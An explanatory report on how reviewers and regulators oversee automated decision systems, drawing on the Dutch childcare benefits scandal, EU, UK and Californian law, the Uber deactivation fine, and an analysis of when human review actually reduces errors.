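# Human oversight of automated decisions: how authorities can hold AI developers to account for bias and false outputs

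## What are automated decision systems, and who oversees them?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses to decide. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, employers to sort candidates, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit and whose claim to investigate. Some systems learn patterns from past data, while others apply rules written by a programmer. Laws in many countries require human oversight of these systems, which can mean that a person checks individual results or that a public authority supervises the organisation that builds or uses the software. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both kinds of oversight, but for years neither protected the affected parents.

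### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses working and studying parents for part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a parent who made a mistake on the form can end up owing money. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to contain errors. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report on how the office had handled applicants' nationality. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the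 childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled past incorrect ones. Each month officials manually checked the hundred highest-scoring applications.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being "not Dutch" raised the score, though according to the office never enough on its own to trigger a check. The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, so reports that give dual nationality as the risk factor, including one by DutchNews (2022), are not quite right. However, the office kept old records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it had no lawful reason to hold, and its staff searched by nationality when they looked for organised fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all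 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Officials ran that search without the risk model.

An official who opened a flagged file could not see which indicators had produced the score. The official's check could delay the family's payments, and it usually brought a letter asking for documents. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid, easily tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office by default added a finding of intent or gross negligence, which took away the right to repay in instalments. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie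 toeslagen* (2026) records that by the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as wronged.

Amnesty calls the risk model a small though important part of the scandal, and the repayment rules would have been ruinous however the office had selected families for checks. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely on average to face checks or enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). That figure covers all of the office's supervision, so it does not isolate the effect of the nationality indicator.

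The Dutch data protection authority received a tip about second nationalities in April 2017. In July the tax authority replied in writing that it held no second-nationality data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The head of the benefits office did not concede until April 2019 that this answer was wrong or incomplete. Investigators went on site that month, and in July 2020 the data protection authority published its finding that the office had discriminated. It fined the minister of finance €2.75 million on 25 November 2021, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The fine came more than four and a half years after the tip and three years after the office had dropped the nationality indicator. A fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a different violation, a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters,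 according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

### Developers, deployers, reviewers and authorities

The developer is the organisation that builds and supplies a system (the EU's AI Act calls this the "provider"), and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. In the Dutch case the tax authority was both, since its own programmers maintained the model. The officials who opened the flagged files were reviewers, people who check individual outputs and can change them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was the supervisory authority, a public body with legal power to examine organisations and impose orders or penalties.

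The developer and the deployer are often separate organisations. An employer that buys a tool to rank CVs, for example, may know little about how the seller built it. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and not in the best position to identify risks. This problem did not arise in the Dutch case, where there was one organisation to investigate and one minister to fine.

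### Three levels of oversight

The reviewer works closest to the person affected, sees one case at a time and can change its outcome, ideally before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Meaningful human involvement is a legal test of whether the reviewer influences the result or just approves it. The EDPS calls it "quasi-automation" when a person formally decides but the system's recommendation shapes the choice. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool.

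Even an excellent reviewer sees only some of a system's decisions. A Dutch official with a hundred flagged files could not see the applications that the office had approved automatically, and so could not tell whether the flagged group contained a disproportionate number of foreigners. The official also could not undo the effects of the selection, because a family that was cleared had already waited for its money and sent in papers.

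The organisation that runs the system can see those patterns because it holds all the scores and outcomes. It can also remove an indicator, retrain the model or switch it off. But what it notices depends on what it looks for. The Dutch office retrained its model regularly, and in October 2018 it removed the nationality indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors. The office got rid of a discriminatory feature, but only as a by-product of seeking accuracy. Amnesty found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it began using the model. It also found that the tax authority had a bad incentive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods. Internal checks can also come late. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) reports that €450,000 of the blacklist fine was for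 waiting more than a year to ask the tax administration's own privacy supervisor for advice.

A supervisory authority works from outside the organisation it investigates, so it sees only the evidence it can obtain. The Dutch investigators made four written demands for documents, visited two offices, took statements from staff and examined the systems. They obtained eight "scorecards" for dates between March 2016 and April 2019, which list the indicators in use and the points attached to each. This gave them a view of the system that no official handling a file had. But they depended on the records that the tax authority had kept. The tax authority said that the nationality indicator went back to 2013, but the investigators could confirm it only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier training. An employee had also deleted the results of the searches by nationality, citing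 data protection rules.

An authority also influences the organisation more than the individual case. The benefits office stopped its searches by nationality in June 2019 and finished deleting the second nationalities in June 2020, both during the investigation and well before any fine. The fine did not reopen any family's file; a separate government body assesses and compensates the parents. There may also be gaps between authorities. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators were responsible for some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinated them.

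### How bias enters a system

Bias here means a systematic difference in a system's outcomes or errors between groups of people that disadvantages one of them. Auditors look for it by comparing outcome and error rates across groups. It can be unintentional and can arise in several ways.

The simplest source of error is unrepresentative data, because a model does badly on cases that were rare in its training examples. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, a kind of scene that was underrepresented in its training data. Similarly, if a developer trains a tool for scoring recorded job interviews mostly on native speakers, the tool will probably misjudge applicants with foreign accents more often, because its training data included few good answers from them.

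Past decisions can also carry bias when developers use them as labels, the "right answers" from which a model learns. In an invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign people apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake. An office checks 100 of the Dutch applications and 500 of the foreign ones, and finds 10 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second. If it records every unchecked application as correct, its records will show an error rate of 1% for Dutch applicants and 5% for foreign ones. A model trained on those records will rate foreigners as the greater risk, the office will check more of them, and the next set of records will show an even higher error rate for them. The Dutch model was open to this problem. The minister of finance told the data protection authority that the office had included the nationality indicator because of what earlier checks had found. Such findings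 alone cannot show whether a group made more mistakes or was checked more often.

Random checks avoid the loop because every applicant has the same chance of selection. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and suggested random sampling as one alternative. In an interview in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), its co-chair Sennay Ghebreab pointed out that the problem had recurred with student grants, where students with a migration background were checked more often. Ghebreab also said that research finds random sampling at least as effective as profiling, but did not name the studies. If that is right, the usual argument for profiling, that it catches more fraud with limited staff, is much weaker.

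The remaining route is a proxy, a feature that looks neutral but correlates with a protected characteristic. Postcode is the standard example. In a city where people of one ethnic background live mostly in a few districts, a model that uses postcodes can treat them differently even without ethnicity data, so deleting the ethnicity column changes little. A pupil's school can also be a proxy. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised pupils' grades with an algorithm that drew on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that disadvantaged students suffered most.

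"Not Dutch" was arguably a stand-in too, in this case for lawful residence. A foreign applicant must live in the country lawfully to have a right to the benefit, so the office had a legitimate reason to check this. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used nationality instead, which put every foreign parent with a valid claim under suspicion. The data protection authority concluded that a less intrusive method had been available.

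### False outputs and disinformation

The Dutch model only ranked applications. The Joint Committee on Human Rights distinguishes such task-specific systems from generative AI, which is built on a model that can do many kinds of task. Chatbots are generative AI, and their typical failure is the false output, meaning an untrue statement produced by an AI system, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

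Disinformation is false content that somebody makes or spreads to deceive, so the text alone may not show whether it is disinformation or a false output. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong closing time for a polling station, that is a false output. If a campaigner asks a chatbot to write a notice with the wrong closing time and sends it to the other side's supporters, the same sentence is disinformation, and there is a culprit to pursue. A false output usually has no culprit, only a developer who could have tested the product better or could now correct it.

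A decision settles something for a particular person, such as whether an office pays a benefit or a bank makes a loan. A chatbot's answer is usually just information. What happens to the voter given the wrong closing time, for example, depends on what the voter does next. The distinction can be unclear. The EDPS includes among its cases Babylon Health's symptom checker, a chatbot offered to patients of Britain's National Health Service. It missed signs of heart attacks and, in one reported instance, suggested "hysteria" to a woman with a breast lump. If a patient reads such advice and then chooses whether to see a doctor, the advice is only a false output. If a clinic let the chatbot decide who gets an appointment, it would be running an automated decision system. So would a caseworker who asks a general chatbot whether a claim looks fraudulent and acts on the reply.

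The two harms therefore need different safeguards. A benefits decision has a file, the applicant can object, and a reviewer can step in before the decision takes effect. An authority can also compare outcomes between groups afterwards. A chatbot's answer normally reaches the user within seconds, without review by an official, and a user who asked because they did not know the answer will struggle to notice a mistake. Developers therefore have to do most of the work of preventing false outputs earlier, when they train and test the model.

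## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

The main European rule on automated decisions about people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It restricts decisions that a machine takes alone rather than requiring a reviewer for every decision, so a case can depend on whether the person involved did enough for the decision not to count as fully automated. Among newer laws, the EU's AI Act lists what a reviewer must be able to do, the United Kingdom's rules allow most automated decisions as long as people can challenge them, and California's privacy rules define human involvement in detail.

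### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 protects people from decisions that software makes without real human involvement, but only if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Data protection authorities treat this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects.

"Decision" has a wide meaning. It can include a refusal, a measure such as blocking an account, and sometimes a credit score. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that scoring someone is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it chooses whether to do business with that person.

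Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the GDPR does not define that word. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 partly clarify it, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, builds on them. Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". They require oversight to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority infers that a decision may still be solely automated if the reviewer has no freedom to look beyond the data the algorithm used. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The authority concedes that nobody has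 yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the loss of a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. Organisations may base these decisions on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of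 substantial public interest laid down in law, and safeguards are required in both cases.

Human review can either keep a decision outside Article 22 or serve as a remedy under it. Suppose an online lender's software rejects an application and sends the refusal at once. Article 22 applies because nobody took part in the decision, and refused credit is one of the preamble's examples. The lender therefore needs an exception, probably the one for contracts, and has to offer the applicant a human review afterwards. Suppose instead that an employee with the authority to approve the loan reads the file, considers the applicant's payslips as well as the score, and refuses the application. Article 22 then does not apply, so the applicant cannot use it to demand a second review.

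### The right to an explanation

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the organisation reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to add to what it had already provided. It had given the customer a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019 an Austrian court found this inadequate, but the customer still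 received nothing more. A second court then noticed that the score she had received indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment used against her had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

That second court appointed an expert, who thought the company should hand over the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The EU's judges instead held that the customer had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the result. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used and how. The judges suggested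 it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. A company might say, for example, that the customer would have passed with two more years at the same address.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The right to an explanation is strong in law, but the person may not get the formula, so someone who suspects that an explanation is false will often need an authority or a court to check it.

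### Has the EU's reform changed Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR so far remains a prohibition with limited exceptions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have had similar doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the second compromise also kept the prohibition.

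That second text did make one change that matters to reviewers, clarifying that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The lender in the example above could then rely on the contract exception without showing that only software could make the decision. The applicant would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that talks on a final law can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. In mid-November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as a proposal. It also reported a European Trade Union Institute study whose authors believe the changes would weaken the data protection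 rights of all workers in the EU.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems, rather than decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit and policing. A tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a recruiter always makes the final choice, but under the GDPR the recruiter's involvement may mean that Article 22 does not apply.

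Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The recruiter using the ranking tool must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves oddly, such as when it starts placing every applicant from one university last. The recruiter must also be able to interpret the scores correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Finally, they must be able to override or ignore a ranking, decide not to use the tool in a particular case, and stop it altogether.

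Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to do these things only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and it contains no general duty to do them on each application. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

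Article 26 covers the deployer, for example the employer that bought the tool. The employer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the work. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. Deployers must tell job applicants, borrowers and others when such a system makes decisions about them or helps someone make them. This last duty covers people whom Article 22 does not, because it applies even when a human decides.

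These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment moved it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists employment and education among the areas with a new timetable. Until the duties apply, a rejected job applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

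### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

An organisation in the UK no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law before it lets software take a significant decision. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, which cannot be "recognised legitimate interests", a new set of public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance. Decisions that use sensitive data require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or a legal authorisation. Within these limits, an organisation may automate decisions if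 it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, describes this as a shift from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog with contributors from the law firm Covington.

In practice, the person affected has to do much of the work of getting a human review. For example, a job applicant whom software rejects overnight has to notice that software made the decision and ask for a person to review it.

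Article 22A defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the EU text does, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new act. The same act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that test, a decision seems not to count as entirely automated if an officer could have objected, even if the officer never opened the file.

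For everyone else, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment, gives the regulator's reading. The reviewer must be able to have real influence before the decision takes effect, and needs the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is right does not count. The specialists who designed the scoring model don't count either, because they finished their work before the candidate applied.

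The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their hiring tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at scores on a dashboard and manually chose who would go through. But the ICO's evidence indicated that the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

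One ICO case study concerns a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A single hiring round can therefore include both kinds of decision, because the successful candidates get a meaningful review and many of the rejected ones do not. The employer must either review every candidate meaningfully or provide the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions.

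The employers took part voluntarily, so the findings cannot show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to the recruitment industry, so this figure is best read as a rough indication. The ICO's evidence is still useful because it shows that employers' descriptions of their process often did not match how managers worked.

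Employers still have no final guidance to follow. The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, the same day as the report, and took comments until 29 May. In June its website still listed *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft. The ICO plans to base a statutory code of practice on it. Under the draft, as Inside Privacy summarises it, reviewers need training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The ICO also encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to all their automated decisions, unless they can reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect.

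### California's definition

California adopted a similar idea in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which its privacy agency finalised in 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

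Human involvement has three parts. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any part is missing, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and explain its logic on request. It must also let them opt out, unless an exception applies, such as a proper appeal to a human reviewer.

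This test is more concrete than the GDPR's single word "solely". It is also more demanding than Article 14 of the AI Act in one respect, because a Californian reviewer has to carry out the analysis, whereas the AI Act's design duty is met if the reviewer is able to. The manager who glances at the red candidates would fail the second part of the test. However, California narrowed its rules before adopting them. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that serves as a key factor. The final version excludes such tools if someone carries out the three-part review.

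### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to their work. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority had already fined Uber twice after the same complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

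The new decision covers deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, permanent removal. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through the platform. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

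Uber disputes much of this. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that company policy includes human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent removals for low ratings, which contradicts the authority. It argued that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

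The disagreement over permanent removals is factual, and a court may have to resolve it. Uber's point about brief suspensions is weaker, at least as a defence under Article 22, because income stops as soon as an account is suspended and the chance to dispute the suspension comes later. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for suspension, so it excludes everyone the systems suspended on suspicion of fraud. It could still affect the size of the fine, which the authority calculated as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had made a final decision. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of appeals.

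### How a nominal reviewer changes the rules

The Uber case was comparatively simple for the authority because it found that no human took part in the suspensions. If an employee had clicked to confirm each one, the authority would have had to show that the clicks involved no real review. That would have required evidence about how long employees spent on each case, what they could see, and how often they disagreed with the system.

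The organisation makes the first judgement about whether its reviewers do enough, and it has a reason to decide that they do. If it concludes that a person was meaningfully involved, it no longer needs one of the three exceptions in the EU, and it can drop the Article 22C safeguards in the UK and the notice and opt-out in California. The guaranteed right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling also applies to automated decisions, so a company can argue that it does not owe one. Regulators may reject the organisation's conclusion, as the ICO did with many employers, but only after they have examined the process. A rejected applicant usually gets the same email whether a manager read the application for ten minutes or glanced at a red label, and so may never learn that there was something to challenge.

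A manager who reviews 600 applications in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases, so a regulator has to argue from the circumstances that 48 seconds was too little.

The AI Act will narrow the gap from December 2027, because its duties for high-risk tools still apply when a person signs off the result. But even if an employer appoints a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the tool, that recruiter can read every application and still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

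## What does a reviewer need in order to correct a system?

A recruiter who is free to overrule a hiring tool still has to notice that the tool is wrong, know what to do about it and be willing to act. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight using requirements like these. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

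### Four conditions for effective oversight

The reviewer must have causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a tool that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the developer. Controls that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, are "pseudo-options" and do not count.

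Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well. The reviewer needs to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if they stepped in. The Dutch officials who could not see which indicators had raised a family's score lacked much of this knowledge. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input. A recruiter who doesn't know that the tool scored a garbled transcript has little chance of judging the score.

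A reviewer needs self-control, which is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails however conscientious the reviewer is.

Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university's admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour. A more ordinary problem is that a reviewer's duties can conflict. An HR manager may have to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates, but the only remedy for unfairness may be to invite people the tool scored lower.

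On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So an organisation cannot fairly blame a reviewer if it gave them no information or no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment whose participants seem to have felt similarly. Those who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one.

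The definition requires "sufficient" knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is, because a radiologist and a factory worker need different things. An authority can therefore use the four conditions to identify what an arrangement lacks, but not to certify that it is good enough.

### Turning the conditions into working arrangements

The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 report and described what happens when an employer neglects them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

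In Australia, the Robodebt system compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, but management had largely created those intentions through the targets, which more staff training would not have changed.

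The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026 for the EU's own institutions, turns these lessons into verifiable arrangements. A reviewer's job description should explicitly authorise them to override the system. Reviewers should also have a formal way to halt it altogether if they suspect a systemic fault, without risking reprisals. They should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing, and those who make emotionally demanding decisions should get breaks to recover.

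Reviewers should be trained before they start work, with exercises based on known failures. The organisation should revisit the training whenever the developer updates the system, because a change in the system's logic can make the old training useless. The reviewer's screen should show a plain-language summary of the reasons for the system's output and a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. The override button should be easy to reach. Where a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, more than one person should review it independently.

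Under the checklist, the organisation should also look for the underlying causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. However, some forms of accountability can backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report each time they override the system may leave a doubtful output alone. Requiring a short reason for some agreements as well would make the effort of agreeing and overriding more equal.

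The EDPS says the checklist is a self-assessment and is not designed as a formal test of compliance. It also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is badly designed, and that the organisation should not deploy it until it has dealt with the risks.

### Dividing the work

A single reviewer can't do all of this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into real-time oversight of single outputs, "systemic" oversight of how the system behaves over time, and "compliance" oversight of whether it meets legal and contractual duties. All three can take place inside one organisation, and an outside authority can add a further layer.

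One worked example is a tool that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning when a transcript looks unreliable, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant directly. A technician compares scores between groups and can switch the scoring off. A compliance officer judges whether the problems the other two report amount to discrimination.

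The manager sees single cases and the technician sees the pattern, so each has to pass on what they find. When Gaube and colleagues used a template to write down the roles for the hiring case, they noticed that two people had formal oversight duties and that neither might take responsibility. They also filled in the template for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that the template helps people spot gaps in a plan, but not that reviewers who work under such a plan catch more errors.

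### When does review reduce errors?

Even a reviewer with all these arrangements will miss some wrong outputs and reverse some right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, gives a way to weigh these two kinds of mistake. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to reviewers. They distinguish sensitivity, how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, how readily someone reports a suspected error. Two reviewers with equal sensitivity can therefore behave very differently if one overrides the system at the slightest doubt and the other only when certain. Benk and Miller (2026) use the same distinction to study how an interface's design shifts the point at which people act.

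The effect on total errors is simple to calculate when each decision is a yes or a no. Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Reversing a wrong yes/no output makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Review therefore removes errors equal to h·p of all cases and adds errors equal to f·(1−p). It lowers the total only if

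h·p > f·(1−p).

A reviewer can correct most of a system's errors and still increase the total by reversing correct outputs. In a hypothetical example, a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. The reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. This corrects 30 of the 50 errors and leaves 20, but it also turns 95 of the 950 right outputs into errors. The final total is 115 errors, more than double the original 50.

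This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Review helps only if the 30 corrections exceed the right outputs it spoils, so f must be below 30/950, or about 3.2%. Equivalently, more than half of all reversals must be correct, but in the example only 30 out of 125 are.

A more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve. If the system gets 1% of cases wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 0.6% of the correct decisions.

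Greater caution alone would help the reviewer in the example only a little. The standard version of signal detection theory, which represents the evidence for right and wrong outputs as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, gives a rough estimate. With the same sensitivity and the best possible threshold, the reviewer would reverse about 12% of the wrong outputs and 0.4% of the right ones. That would correct about six errors and add about three, leaving 47 instead of 50. Telling reviewers to be more careful or more sceptical only moves the threshold. A large improvement requires greater sensitivity, which may come from more time, more expertise, or information that the system did not have, such as what the applicant says in a phone call.

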